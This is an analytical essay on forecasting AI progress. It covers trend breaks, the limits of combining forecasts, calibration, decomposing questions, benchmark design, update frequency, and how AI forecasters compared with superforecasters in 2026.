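Forecasters who accurately extended the 2023 trend would still have underestimated later progress. Using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number, rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year after that. A forecast that assumed the old rate would have been about 12 points too low by the end of 2025, equivalent to more than nine months of progress at the new rate.

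Nobody could have identified this change from the data available in 2023. Even with data up to the end of 2025, Epoch AI's 90% interval for the date of the change runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and its interval for the size of the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times. The estimate is based on only 17 record-setting models.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also tested which kinds of curve would have worked as forecasts. It fitted eight curves to the early part of each series, checked their predictions against later results, and repeated this with a little more data each time. This is a better test than fitting a curve to all the data at once. Progress had clearly sped up on three of four measures. The best fit used one straight line for ordinary models and a steeper one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Forecasters could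 not have used that fit in 2023, because OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. The three measures also mostly cover mathematics and programming. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which models get only five attempts.

After a sudden jump, an extrapolation can depend almost entirely on where it starts. OpenAI's o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to a reported 25.2% in December 2024, and a year later the best score was about 41%. A forecaster who started from 25.2%, leaving out the jump, and extended the growth in the odds would have expected roughly 55% by September 2026. One who started from 2%, treating the jump as part of the trend, would have expected nearly 90%. The best score turned out to be 94%, but at the end of 2025 it wasn't obvious which starting point was right.

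In 2023, forecasters could have given some probability to a change of pace in either direction. If the index might rise by 8 or by 15 points a year, the halfway forecast of 11.5 will be wrong in both cases. Giving each pace its own probability, with a range around it, is more informative. Todd often chose a number halfway between the two trends. By the end of 2025, he had stopped doing this and had begun to treat equal multiples as equal steps. By his own assessment, his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

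### Combining forecasts

Averaging many people's forecasts removes the errors that differ from person to person, but keeps the ones they share. Suppose everyone's forecast is off by the same amount b, plus a random error of typical size s that is independent of everyone else's. The expected squared error of the average of n forecasts is then

b² + s²/n.

If b is 10 points and s is 20, one forecaster is typically off by about 22 points, and the average of a hundred forecasters is typically off by about 10. Adding a million more forecasters would barely reduce the average's error.

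AI Impacts and Metaculus were already combining forecasts in 2023, so forecasters had not overlooked this method. In the 2022 tournament, taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy but did not beat simple trend extrapolation. Experts, superforecasters and the public all expected too little progress on FrontierMath in 2025, so combining their forecasts would not have fixed the error.

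Adding forecasters can make the average worse if they are much less accurate than the rest. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a Metaculus contest between AI programs and ten professional forecasters. A team of the ten best programs scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, and a team of all 274 programs scored 12.08 points below.

Combining forecasts works best when they make different mistakes. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater and tested on 1,610 questions from a prediction market. The system was slightly less accurate than the market prices, but combining the two was more accurate than using the prices alone. For AI forecasts in 2023, this suggests that mixing the crowd's median with a trend line would have helped more than adding people who read the same news,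 because the trend line's errors probably had different causes.

### Matching ranges to past errors

Forecasters whose past ranges were too narrow can work out how much to widen the next ones. Suppose someone has given twenty ranges at 80% confidence. For each one, they divide the distance from the middle of the range to the result by half the range's width. A value above 1 means the result fell outside the range. If the sixteenth smallest value is 1.6, ranges 1.6 times as wide would have contained sixteen of the twenty results, which is 80%. For benchmark scores, the calculation works better with the logarithm of the odds, which keeps every range between 0% and 100%.

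In 2023, forecasters already had some of the evidence for wider ranges, since the early Metaculus forecasts and Hypermind's forecasts for 2022 had both proved overconfident. But widening the ranges in AI Digest's survey at the end of 2024 would have made most of the benchmark forecasts worse, because those ranges were already about the right width. The revenue ranges did need widening, but AI companies had earned so little before 2023 that forecasters had few past errors to learn from.

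Correcting for past errors should sometimes make forecasts bolder. Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge too much, and may give 60% when 85% would be right. Their system corrects for this by pushing probabilities away from 50%. For example, squaring the odds turns 70% into 84% and 30% into 16%. Widening every range because the future is uncertain would make this error worse.

### Splitting the question

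A forecast about AI's effects on work combines several guesses. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that AI will be able to do most of a programmer's tasks by a certain date. If it can, they give a 50% chance that it will be reliable enough to work unsupervised, and if it is, a 20% chance that most employers will have replaced their programmers by then. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 8%. Emad Mostaque's forecast that there would be no programmers in five years needed all three to be very likely.

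Economists at Goldman Sachs were already doing something similar in 2023. They estimated separately which tasks AI could do and how long businesses would take to adopt it, and their dates have held up better than Mostaque's so far. Metaculus users could have done the same for the question about weakly general AI, which has four requirements. If a forecaster in March 2023 had given 95% each to the SAT and the pronoun test by the end of 2025, 80% to the Turing test and 40% to the video game, the chance of all four would have been about 29% if they were independent, and at most 40% if they were not. A median of mid-2025 was hard to justify without much more confidence about the game.

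Splitting a question can also show where people disagree. In a small pilot, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute described hypothetical results on tests of AI's research ability. They asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how much each result would speed up AI progress and change society. Separating this question from whether the result will happen can show which of the two people disagree about.

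These conditional forecasts are easy to misread. If people expect high unemployment in a world where AI passes some test, the test result and the unemployment may have a common cause, such as a recession that pushes companies to automate. Conditional forecasts may also be harder to make well. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasting systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions.

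### Rules that outlast the test

Benchmarks now wear out faster than forecasting questions do. Once the best score is near 100%, further progress is invisible, and a forecaster who expected it gets no credit. The fix is to put several tests on one scale, so that a harder test takes over as an easier one fills up. Epoch AI uses a method from educational testing, in which the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

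1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Take a = 1 and suppose a model's ability rises from 0 to 2. On questions of difficulty 0, its expected score goes from 50% to 88%, but on questions of difficulty 4 it goes only from 2% to 12%. The two gains look very different but represent the same improvement. With a fixed, a steady rise in ability also multiplies the odds by the same factor each year, so this is the scale from the first example extended to many tests.

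The formula was old in 2023, but nobody then maintained a public index like Epoch AI's, and few early models had enough test results in common to build a good one. METR's measure, the length of task that AI can complete, has no upper limit in principle, but METR published it only in March 2025. It can also stop distinguishing between stronger models unless someone writes and times longer tasks. METR estimated about 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, with an uncertainty range from less than 2 hours to more than 20. According to a summary by Globaia, METR treats its measurements above 16 hours as less reliable.

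Question writers in 2023 could also have specified which version of the test counts, who runs it, how much computing a model may use, whether the model must be on sale, and which test to use if the first one changes. Rules like these would have settled the disputes over o3's ARC-AGI-1 score and prevented the trouble that OSWorld's revision caused. Question writers can also ask for a probability distribution over dates instead of asking whether an event will happen by a deadline. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), who surveyed AI researchers in 2019, point out that someone who gives a high probability to an event happening by 7 July scores badly if it happens on 14 July, although the forecast was nearly right.

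Question writers can also avoid depending on a test by naming a judge. One question in the 2022 tournament depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists by 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The drawback is that forecasters have to predict that person's standards as well as the technology.

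### Updating often and keeping the reasons

The best evidence on how often to revise a forecast comes from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied 515 people who forecast on 481 questions, and tested the patterns it found on questions it had set aside. People who made small, frequent revisions had Brier scores about a third lower (lower is better) than people who made large, infrequent ones. People who repeatedly confirmed an old forecast tended to be less accurate.

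This doesn't mean that forecasters should force themselves to take small steps. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the scores with every revision shrunk by up to 30%, accuracy fell by as much as 4%. Making the revisions 20 to 30% larger improved it by only 0.3%. The people who took small steps were mostly those whose first forecasts were good enough to need little correction. Frequent updaters, by contrast, started no better than anyone else but finished well ahead.

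An hour's training also improved accuracy by roughly 8 to 10%. The organisers randomly assigned about half of the participants to the course, which covered finding base rates, combining sources and revising forecasts. Those who took it made revisions that were 12% smaller.

Forecasters could have read this research in 2020, but it fits AI imperfectly. Half of the study's questions lasted less than about three months, and news on them usually came in small pieces. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not hold where a few events carry most of the information, as in drug trials. AI is similar, because much of the information comes from a few model releases. Someone who moved a FrontierMath forecast by only two points after o3 would have been updating as skilled forecasters usually do, but would have been badly wrong. A sensible rule for AI is to revise forecasts on fixed dates,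 so that the timing doesn't depend on excitement, and also whenever a result falls far outside the forecast.

It also helps to ask the same people each time. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues surveyed a new group of AI researchers and re-surveyed people who had answered the 2016 survey. The new group's median date for human-level machine intelligence was 2060, close to the 2016 figure of 2058 calculated in the same way. But among the 49 people whose answers could be matched across the surveys, the date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076. Neither change was statistically significant, but a difference in who answered could explain only the first. If AI Impacts had also re-surveyed people in 2023, it would have known how much of the 13-year fall came from researchers changing their minds.

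Forecasters who write down their reasons can find out later which assumption failed, even though writing them down does not by itself make a forecast more accurate. The AI Futures Project had written down its reasons, so it could separate a faster measured trend from Daniel Kokotajlo's impression of a single model.

### Moving every date earlier

Many forecasts in mathematics and programming were too low, but expecting everything sooner would have made other forecasts worse. Forecasters had evidence of this in March 2023, when Levermore found that dividing every predicted wait in the 2016 survey by 1.5 would have made its Brier score clearly worse. The same correction would have hurt the 2022 tournament's climate forecasts and the March 2023 date for weakly general AI, which were already too optimistic.

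Dividing every expected wait by a small factor, such as 1.5, would have made the other forecasts little worse, but it would hardly have helped with the largest error. In October 2023, researchers expected to wait 27 years for AI to solve a famous open problem. Dividing by 1.5 gives 18 years, or 2041, which is still 15 years too late.

Adjusting forecasts for particular subjects was easier to defend. By June 2023, past results showed that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and, in Levermore's judgement, overestimated progress in robotics. This justified somewhat higher forecasts for test scores, but not earlier dates for robots or AGI. Higher forecasts would have been more accurate for the MATH benchmark, but the evidence gave no reason to expect that AI would come close to solving a Millennium Prize problem within three years.

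### Forecasting practice in 2026

Several groups now use some of these methods. The AI Futures Project began publishing roughly quarterly updates this year, with full distributions and the reasons for each change. Kokotajlo and colleagues called this schedule tentative in their April update and have kept to it since. The Forecasting Research Institute puts new questions to its LEAP panel in regular rounds, and had published the fifth round by February, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Epoch AI tests its trend lines on data that were not used to fit them. These changes are too recent for anyone to have measured how much they improve forecasts of AI progress.

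The clearest measured gains are in forecasts that AI systems make about subjects other than AI capabilities. In *ForecastBench* (2024), which introduced a continually updated set of 1,000 questions about future events, expert forecasters beat the best language model. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters still had a modest lead when GPT-4.5 was the best model tested. They quote the statistician Nate Silver as expecting AI to take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen as expecting one to two years.

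Cowen looks much closer to being right. In July 2026, several AI systems were statistically tied with superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, Cassi AI's, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. Alur and colleagues also found that single runs of their system were unstable and that averaging many runs was essential. Combining forecasts and correcting known biases therefore do improve forecasts, at least for machines that can easily repeat the work.

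A weakness of the comparison with people is that the superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024, and the institute estimates how they would have done on later ones. Hatch objects in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the AI systems are answering completely different questions from the superforecasters. The objection is fair, although Hatch writes for Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions. The institute planned a new round with human forecasters for this autumn.

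Metaculus avoids the problem by giving people and programs the same questions. Its professional forecasters beat the best team of programs by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer. The summer lead could easily be due to chance, but four of the ten professionals still beat every individual program. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he has changed his mind since writing a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, though he now works with an AI forecasting company.

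Most of these questions are about subjects such as elections, prices and conflicts, and skill at answering them has not carried over to forecasting AI progress. Alexander reports that early this summer, the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. OpenAI published a solution to one in September.
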